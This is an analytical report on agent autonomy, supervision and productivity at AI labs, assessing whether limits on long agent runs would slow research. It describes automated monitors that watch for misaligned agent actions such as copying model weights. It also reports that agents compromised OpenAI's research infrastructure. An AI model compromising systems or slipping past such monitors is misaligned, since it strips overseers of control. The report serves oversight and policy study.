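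An agent-workday is eight hours, so 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher come to almost 46 hours of running time a day, or about two agents working around the clock. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching agents could give each hour of agent work ten and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes in August. Most of this work must therefore run without anyone following it every few steps.

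OpenAI's September report gives the total running time but not the length of each run, so the 46 hours could consist of two 23-hour runs or about 550 five-minute ones. A one-hour cap would break up the 23-hour runs but wouldn't affect the five-minute ones.

In the simple model of delegation, a person who spends 54 minutes on each task can handle about nine tasks a day. Dividing 46 hours of running time among nine tasks gives about five hours per task, more than twice the two hours assumed in the model. Agents that start other agents may account for part of the difference, because five agents running in parallel for one hour add up to five hours of running time. Researchers may also spend much less than 54 minutes on each task, and running time can't show whether the work suffers as a result.

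Spending is an even weaker guide. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, which EconoTimes puts at 62% above September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to more activity and partly to more expensive models and changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

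According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for one second would have taken more than 1,700 people working full time. Anthropic uses automated monitors instead. One examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks about one in 47,000. Another reads transcripts afterward and flags about 100,000 a week, and classifiers pass the most serious 50 or so to human reviewers.

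These monitors look for dangerous or misaligned behavior, such as an agent copying a model's weights, not for badly designed experiments or unjustified conclusions. Catching those still depends on the researcher who gave the agent the task.

### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI measured success with an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records into categories. OpenAI grouped researchers' tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those with firm evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. It also left out any point on its success chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates rose in several time bands between January and July. But in the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour band involved at least one intervention.

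So for each long task that an agent finished alone, it finished more than one with human help. EconoTimes reports that agents completed 13% of four- to eight-hour tasks alone in March. If over half of that month's successes also involved an intervention, agents completed more than 26% in total, with or without help. The help may not always have been decisive, because a researcher may step in after a change of mind or to speed up a run that would have succeeded anyway.

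The delegation formula gives a rough value for that help. At October's unaided success rate of 35%, handing over a six-hour task saves 91 minutes on average if the person redoes every failure by hand. If a 15-minute correction and a second 20-minute review after each failure rescue as many tasks as the agent finishes alone, the average saving rises to 194 minutes. The steering then adds 103 minutes, more than the 91 saved without it.

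The count of interventions doesn't include when people stepped in, so a correction four minutes into a task counts the same as one after four hours. That timing matters for limits on long runs. A rule requiring regular check-ins would change little about how these tasks get done if researchers mostly correct agents early, but it would interrupt them often if they mostly wait for a finished result and then send it back.

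OpenAI's November report used an updated method to measure how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for model inference and serving (running a trained model for its users).

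That difference determines whether delegating the work is worthwhile. If each task took a person three hours, delegating it took 35 minutes of instructions and review, and a person redid every failure, delegating the monitoring would save 107 minutes on average and delegating the serving code would save ten. OpenAI's rates cover tasks of varying length, so the true savings will differ, but people clearly gain most by staying involved in work like serving code.

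A cap on run length is also awkward for monitoring. Someone has to watch a training run for as long as it lasts, which can be days, but the judgments are small and repetitive. A one-hour cap would therefore restrict the work that agents do most reliably. The cap would have almost no effect if a program could restart the agent each hour with the notes from the last session. But if a person had to approve every restart, much of the tedium that makes monitoring worth delegating would return.

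### Better agents or easier tasks

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in success rates since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The success rates for monitoring and serving code show how large this effect could be. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and agents got no better at either, increasing monitoring's share of the tasks from zero to 39% would raise the overall success rate from 25% to 46%, about the same increase as OpenAI recorded for two- to four-hour tasks.

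A shift that large within one time band seems unlikely, and part of the change probably went the other way. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks. Sorting by time removes most of the effect of length, but high-level tasks are probably harder than routine ones of the same length. Delegating more of them would therefore hide some of the agents' improvement. Agents also improved quickly over this period on benchmarks, where the tasks stay the same. Better agents therefore probably explain much of the rise, though nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much.

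Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate has risen on what looks like harder work. It sorted Claude Code sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended, where open-ended means the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded on 76% of open-ended problems in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. The engineer's two-hour investigation of the crashing training jobs was one of these problems.

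Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A session could therefore count even if a person took part throughout, answering questions and setting the next task. The 76% measures how often Claude gets things right in ordinary use, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which covers work without any human intervention.

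The companies also treat unclear outcomes differently. OpenAI drops tasks without firm evidence of the outcome, which probably favors work that is easy to check. Anthropic lets the judge decide, even on open-ended problems that may have no agreed answer, so a mistake that both the user and the judge miss counts as a success. Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often over a year. Some of that decline may be because people check Claude's work less closely as they come to trust it.

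Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the company's engineers had missed. In the earlier example, delegating a three-hour task took 104 minutes if the reviewer caught nine failures in ten. Adding a second reviewer that catches a third of the remaining failures would cut this to 87 minutes. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time people spend on false alarms.

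### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of figures that AI companies could publish: AI's share of research and development, how well people and monitors oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August.

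The word "led" comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full automation). At level 4, the AI takes a high-level request and does most of the task, while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic gives the example of Claude diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing and testing it, and then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks in each category and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of AI use. The index weights tasks by human working time, so the 26% of internal AI research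 and development that Claude reportedly leads is not a share of code or results.

The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. No category reached full automation. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI collaborates with a person, so roughly two-thirds was collaborative work that Claude did not lead. A limit on long runs would probably not affect much of this collaborative work, since a person already takes part in it. But the scale describes who does most of the work, not how long the agent runs between human inputs. Level 4 work could include a result that an engineer approves after ten minutes or after ten hours.

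According to Globaia, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and fell within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time, so the levels are hard to tell apart even for people who do the work.

Errors of one level matter most at the line between collaborating and leading. More work sits just below that line than above it, so errors that are equally likely in both directions inflate the share of work that Claude led. If the judge misclassified 10% of the tasks that belonged on each side, the true share would be about 20%, not 26%. The rise since February is far too large for such errors to explain, unless the judge changed during that period.

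### Choosing what to do next

Agents do little of the work of deciding what research to do. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by the six phases of Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

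Token counts understate planning, since a decision to drop a project may take two sentences while the project's code takes 2,000 lines. But other evidence is consistent with the counts. Epoch AI rated 62 research tasks by how much of the work AI typically does. It put choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. OpenAI staff interviewed in November criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

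Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgment by replaying 129 research sessions from January to March 2026 and having models propose an alternative to the researcher's detour. A Claude model judged the proposals with access to how each session had turned out. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, from five months later, won 64%.

The choice of moments biases the comparison in the model's favor, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a researcher and a model make equally good decisions on average, each with an occasional bad one. If the comparison includes only the researcher's bad decisions, the model will appear to do better, because its own bad decisions weren't singled out in the same way.

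The judge's information creates another bias. It showed that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but it couldn't show any trouble the model's step would have caused, because nobody had carried that step out.

At the 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, the model would win half of all comparisons only if detours made up more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions. The 127 moments favor the researcher as much as the other 129 favor the model, so the true win rate lies somewhere between the two. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because every model was tested on the same 129 moments.

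Even if the advantage at choosing the next step is real, it wouldn't show that agents should work alone, because a researcher in a live session can consider the model's suggestion and take it when it looks better. The replay therefore suggests that newer models are more useful as advisers, and a limit on run length would still allow researchers to use them that way.

### Faster code and faster models

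The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer is the company figure that comes closest to tracking longer autonomous work over time. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, which Anthropic connects with models working autonomously for longer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

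The timing is consistent with longer runs raising output, but the models also got better at every kind of task during the same months, including short supervised ones. Staff could therefore have merged more code in 2026 even without longer runs. Anthropic's caveat that the figure overstates productivity applies here too. The study of GitHub developers described earlier, which did separate the two kinds of tool, found only about a sixth more commits when developers added autonomous agents to interactive tools.

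METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models improve, rather than how much code the company produces. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on October 29. These staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

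The main estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score and gives more credit for doing well on harder ones. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including unreleased ones, and fitted separate trends to the periods before and after October 2025. Scores rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and about 29 in the second. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

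The figure depends on how METR calculates it. Other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models to the data gave 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

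METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used the 80% figure to estimate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to 2^0.8, the result of attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale.

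### Why METR's figure can't isolate long runs

The same arithmetic gives a range for how much limiting long runs could slow Anthropic's pace. If such runs contributed nothing to AI's part of the speedup, the pace would stay at twice the old rate. If they contributed half, it would fall to 2^0.6, or about 1.5 times the old rate, and if they contributed all of it, to 2^0.2, or about 1.15 times. This assumes that no supervised work would replace the lost runs, so the actual slowdown would probably be smaller.

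METR's method can't show where in this range the answer lies. It compares Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025, and researchers used every kind of AI assistance in both periods. There was no comparison group that used AI only for short supervised tasks. The estimate also covers one company and well-specified tasks, which suit autonomous agents best.

The evidence suggests that long runs were not the main cause of the speedup. METR concluded that it comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". The faster trend began in October 2025, and Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Research also takes months to show up in a finished model, so much of the early acceleration must have come from work that people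 led.

Neither point is conclusive. An engineer who has Claude investigate a crash for two hours is getting help in METR's sense, even though Claude is working autonomously. The trend line also covers a whole year, and the later months, when Claude led much more of the work, may have raised it.

The evidence that could settle the matter may be among the material Anthropic redacted. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR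 did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic's private figures were also less reassuring than its public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the risk report that the company issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed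 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### When OpenAI restricted its agents

The closest thing to a recorded test of a limit came at OpenAI in July and August 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its container service, which provides the sealed-off environments that models work in during training. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and getting feedback, on its latest models intended for release. The computing power used for this training fell sharply while teams adapted.

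On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while other models' use rose 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by about 2%.

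The 85% is the share of the displaced computing time that went to other work, not the share of the research value that was preserved. Processors are expensive, so a company will find something to run on them whenever they are free. The loss depends on how useful the replacement work was. If an hour of it was worth a fraction x of an hour on Astra, the restriction lost a share 1 − 0.85x of the displaced work's value. That is 15% if the replacement work was equally useful and 58% if it was half as useful. OpenAI did not measure the results, though researchers told colleagues that they had found other uses for the computing power.

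The baseline for the 59.2% figure was also unusual. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures. Part of the later fall may have come from those tests ending, in which case the restriction displaced less ordinary research than the figure suggests.

The episode provides even less evidence about run length, because OpenAI restricted where its models could run, not how long an agent could work. After August 7, researchers replaced one model with another, but under a limit on run length they would have to replace the agent's unattended hours with their own attention, which they don't have to spare. In the earlier example of a three-hour task, three required stops of ten minutes raised the human time from 54 minutes to 84, and no amount of free computing power would offset the increase.

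The effect of a limit would also depend on how widely it applied. In August researchers could switch to models that the new rules did not cover, and total use barely changed. In July OpenAI restricted a service that many projects shared, and use dropped sharply. A cap on run length for a single model would probably have little effect on total use, as in August. A cap on every model would prevent switching, but researchers could still split a long task into shorter runs with notes passed between them, which works well when a program can score each attempt. To measure any loss that remained despite this workaround, a company would have to cap run length for randomly chosen teams and compare their results with those of other teams. No company appears to have published such a trial.

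## Records of how the public supervises agents

Agents sold to the public also generate records of when people step in, and these cover far more users than records from the AI companies' own research teams. For the autonomy study that found a median run of 45 seconds, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't link individual API actions into sessions.

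### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand, was just under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes by early January 2026 and about 42 minutes by the February report. Almost every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same. Anthropic suggests that the slight fall after January happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

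The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. That is plausible, but the rise would also look smooth if users switched to each new model gradually.

A one-hour cap would have stopped fewer than one in a thousand of these turns. Long turns account for more of the work than their number suggests, but probably still not much. If one turn in a thousand lasted 42 minutes and the other 999 averaged two minutes, the long turn would take up about 2% of the agent's running time. However, these figures cover only interactive sessions, and the longest runs are probably those that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard.

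### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

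These two trends are compatible because users can make the same correction by refusing approval or by interrupting. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can object only by interrupting. If a user wanted to correct one turn in ten, switching to automatic approval would make them interrupt more often without correcting the agent any more than before.

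Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, or may know better when to step in. The default settings also make beginners more likely to approve each step. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to give agents more freedom from the start.

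The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they do leave 91% of turns alone. If interruptions were independent, rates of 5% and 9% per turn would mean at least one interruption in about 19% and 31% of four-turn sessions. Both session rates are well below the rate at OpenAI, where over half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, but those tasks were much longer.

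Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the API data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. These percentages are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise individual actions least on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to make a mistake.

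Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its records show that many users stop approving each action when they have the choice. The argument applies less directly to a cap on run length, which would still let the agent take many actions between check-ins. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare results before releasing them. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to give agents more autonomy.

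### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap grows as tasks get harder. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Another Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The table shows the most common causes.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
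|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
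| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's stops (the 35% and the 13%) were about what the person wanted, and that kind of help should stay useful as agents make fewer mistakes. But in the 12% where Claude asked for access, the person could have arranged it before leaving the agent to work.

Stopping an agent at fixed times would usually miss the moments when it has a question. Letting it ask whenever it needs to would help more, provided it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic can't confirm that Claude does. Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and features such as Plan Mode, in which it proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

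### Chat compared with single requests

The best-known figures on how much a person's steering improves the result come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude judged whether each had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person alone. Most of the sample came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of about two hours on METR's benchmark.

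| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time a person spends with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Requests handed over with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Share of computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. In chat it fell much more slowly, reaching 50% at an estimated 19 hours. That estimate extrapolates a straight line, so a small change in the line would change it substantially. A line from the average chat task (3.1 hours, 67%) to 50% at 19 hours drops by about one percentage point per hour. If Claude had overrated success in chat by five points, the estimate would fall to about 14 hours.

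Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each one. If so, the extra attention easily saves more time than it takes. Chat users spend about ten minutes more per task, which is worthwhile on a 3.1-hour task if it raises the success rate by more than five and a half points, assuming people redo failures by hand. The gap in success rates between chat and the API is 18 points, so supervision would need to explain only about a third of it.

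Choice of task could explain some of the gap. Anthropic notes that companies use the API for work that suits automation, while chat users pick tasks that benefit from iteration, and that both avoid tasks they expect to fail. The API's larger share of programming tasks explains little of the gap. One large group of software requests in chat succeeded 61% of the time. If that rate held for all computer and mathematical tasks in chat, the other chat tasks would have succeeded about 70% of the time. With the API's mix of the two, chat's success rate would then fall only from 67% to about 65.5%. Differences within each category could matter much more, but the data don't show them.

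The gap probably also comes from how Anthropic recorded the two kinds of use. Each API record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A reply that completes one step of a five-hour task may look like a failure to a judge who can't see the later steps. This would lower the API's measured success most on long tasks, where the two lines diverge.

The 3.5 hours is a poor estimate of what an unattended agent can do. Unlike a model giving a single reply, an agent on a long run can test its work, read the error messages and try again many times before it reports back. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that feedback helps than that it must come from a person.

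Later editions of the Index separate people's habits from their choice of task more carefully. In Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful chats about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points within the same narrowly defined task, and about four after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country. So task choice explains less than half of the advantage. The longer-standing users also delegated less and iterated more, which is consistent with steering being useful. But they may be more skilled, and people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took the sample.

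In a report covering the spring of 2026, Anthropic rated how much autonomy people gave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product for delegating work. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when producing the same kinds of output, and one-third from a different mix of outputs. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, the difference in autonomy was still 0.26 points. How closely people supervise AI therefore depends on the product as well as the task. The analysis didn't test whether the blog posts written from one prompt were as good.

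### Who makes the decisions

A short prompt can leave every choice to the agent or none of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes an attempt to measure directly how people and Claude divide decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

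A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. It took about eight actions per turn when people kept control of execution and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. People who decide the plan and leave the details to the agent would already meet a limit on long runs, as long as each turn stays short.

Anthropic had Claude rate each person's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce.

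Expert prompts led to an average of 12 actions, compared with five for novice prompts, and to more than five times as much text. Most of this difference comes from the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-level expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more text. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that is about 40% more actions and 60% more text.

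Users with more expertise also had better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons control for the type of work, its value, the month, the subject and the broad occupation.

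Coding experience mattered less than subject expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Users with intermediate knowledge of the subject did nearly as well as experts, so a person who steers an agent seems to need a working knowledge of the subject more than mastery of it.

Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make the person in charge look more expert. Part of the link between expertise and success may also come from experts asking for tests more often, since passing tests count as evidence of success. The records don't show whether anyone used the code afterward, and the study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity.

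### When Cursor made its agent the default

Product changes can provide a comparison group that ordinary records lack. Cursor, the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial, introduced an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way of generating code. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the effect in 2025. He compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* His method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change in output from the first group's, which removes any trend that affected both equally.

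After the change, organizations with Cursor merged 39% more code per week. Their rate of reverting (undoing) merged changes did not rise significantly in the following six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell.

The comparison group had only eight organizations, so one unusual company could shift the estimate. Because none of them had access to Cursor, the 39% may include gains from Cursor's other features if people were still learning to use them. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, welcomed the results but cautioned that no single measure captures the economic effect of AI on software engineering.

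A low revert rate is weak evidence of quality, because teams undo changes that break something but usually leave clumsy code that works. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (Kästner and Vasilescu, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The gain in speed was short-lived, while code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed higher. These findings are compatible with a low revert rate if the harm builds up slowly or if companies review code more strictly than volunteers do.

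Sarkar also studied how 86,665 developers in 1,000 organizations worked. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code 6% more often and were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code. With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced developers accepted more suggestions. This fits Anthropic's finding that people who can say precisely what they want get more out of agents.

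The study measures the move to an agent that people used inside their editor, so it isn't evidence about unattended runs. More recent data from Cursor on its cloud agents, which run on remote computers, come closer to that. In June 2026, longer conversations with these agents were more likely to end in a pull request, but the share of those pull requests that people merged fell from 67% to 59%. Cursor says the additional pull requests more than made up for this, which means the share of conversations that produced a pull request rose by at least 14%. At those merge rates, reviewers would have examined about 1.7 pull requests for each one merged, up from 1.5.

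### Seven people at METR

METR studied a much smaller group in more detail, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time each person had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Typing to three agents in the same window counted as ten minutes, not 30.

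The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, after allowing for uncertainty. The table shows each person's central estimate and the average number of main agents working at once, not counting helpers those agents started. The last column is the savings divided by the number of agents.

| Person | Agents at once | Time savings | Savings per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6× | 5.0× |
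| B | 1.52 | 6.3× | 4.2× |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1× | 3.6× |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9× | 3.3× |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3× | 2.8× |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2× | 2.5× |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1× | 2.0× |

People who ran more agents at once saved more time. But the number of agents doesn't explain the whole difference, because person A's savings were 5.5 times person G's in total and 2.5 times person G's per agent. Person A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more while he started others. He often had more than ten sessions open. In his most extreme case, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and the agent did an estimated 785 minutes of work, a 196-fold saving. This is the clearest example in the usage records of long runs saving attention, but it comes from one unusually committed person who used Claude Code for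 more than 11 hours a day.

METR calls the estimates a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons. When METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with people's on 34 transcripts, GPT-5's were usually longer and typically off by a factor of two to three. Staff also specialize, so they would have worked faster than a general engineer. Some of the work would never have been done without AI. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI, and counting it as worthless would reduce a tenfold saving to 5.3-fold. The figures also cover only work done with Claude Code, so by Amdahl's law the gain over a whole day is usually smaller.

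The method may also miss review time, because half an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing doesn't count. This matters most for long runs, where people type little and have a lot to check. For person A, the estimates imply about 130 hours of ordinary engineering work per day, which is hard to take literally as a measure of value.

METR thinks its randomized trials may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents, because developers worked on one task at a time. It suggests letting participants in future trials work on several tasks at once. The transcripts can't show how much of the additional work was worth doing.

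### What records can't show without a comparison group

People decide how closely to supervise an agent partly by how hard they expect the task to be, so useful supervision can look harmful in usage records. Suppose people leave agents alone on 100 easy tasks, of which 90 succeed, and supervise them on 100 hard tasks, of which 50 succeed. In the records, the success rate would be 40 percentage points higher without supervision. But if the agents would have completed only 30 of the hard tasks alone, supervision added 20 successes.

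Comparing similar tasks reduces this problem. Yang (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, matched near-identical requests that people sent to the search tool and the agent offered by Perplexity, an AI search company. The agent worked on its own for 26 minutes, compared with 33 seconds for search, and people were less dissatisfied with it. But people who send the same request to different tools may want different things from the answer. The tools also differ in ways other than running time, so even a perfect match wouldn't isolate the value of the longer run.

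Session records rarely include important outcomes such as the time people spent checking the result elsewhere, the errors they found a month later, or what they would have done without the agent. A randomized trial of run length would also have to track these, for example by checking how much of the work was still in use months later.

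## Surveys of developers and researchers

Usage records rarely show what people would have done without an agent, so researchers also ask them directly. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that can't be scored automatically. But respondents have to imagine working without AI, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks of an hour or two.

### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

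For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic's most capable models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Staff estimated how much of their work involved Claude and how much more they got done because of it, for the time of the survey and for a year earlier. The last row of the table applies Amdahl's law to their average answers.

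| | A year earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that involved Claude | 28% | 59% |
| Reported gain in productivity | 20% | 50% |
| Implied speedup on the work that involved Claude | 2.5× | 2.3× |

Staff seem to have gained more mainly because they used Claude for more of their work, not because it sped up each piece more. The calculation treats the averages as if they described one person, and the earlier figures rely on staff's memories of a year earlier, so the small drop in the last row means little.

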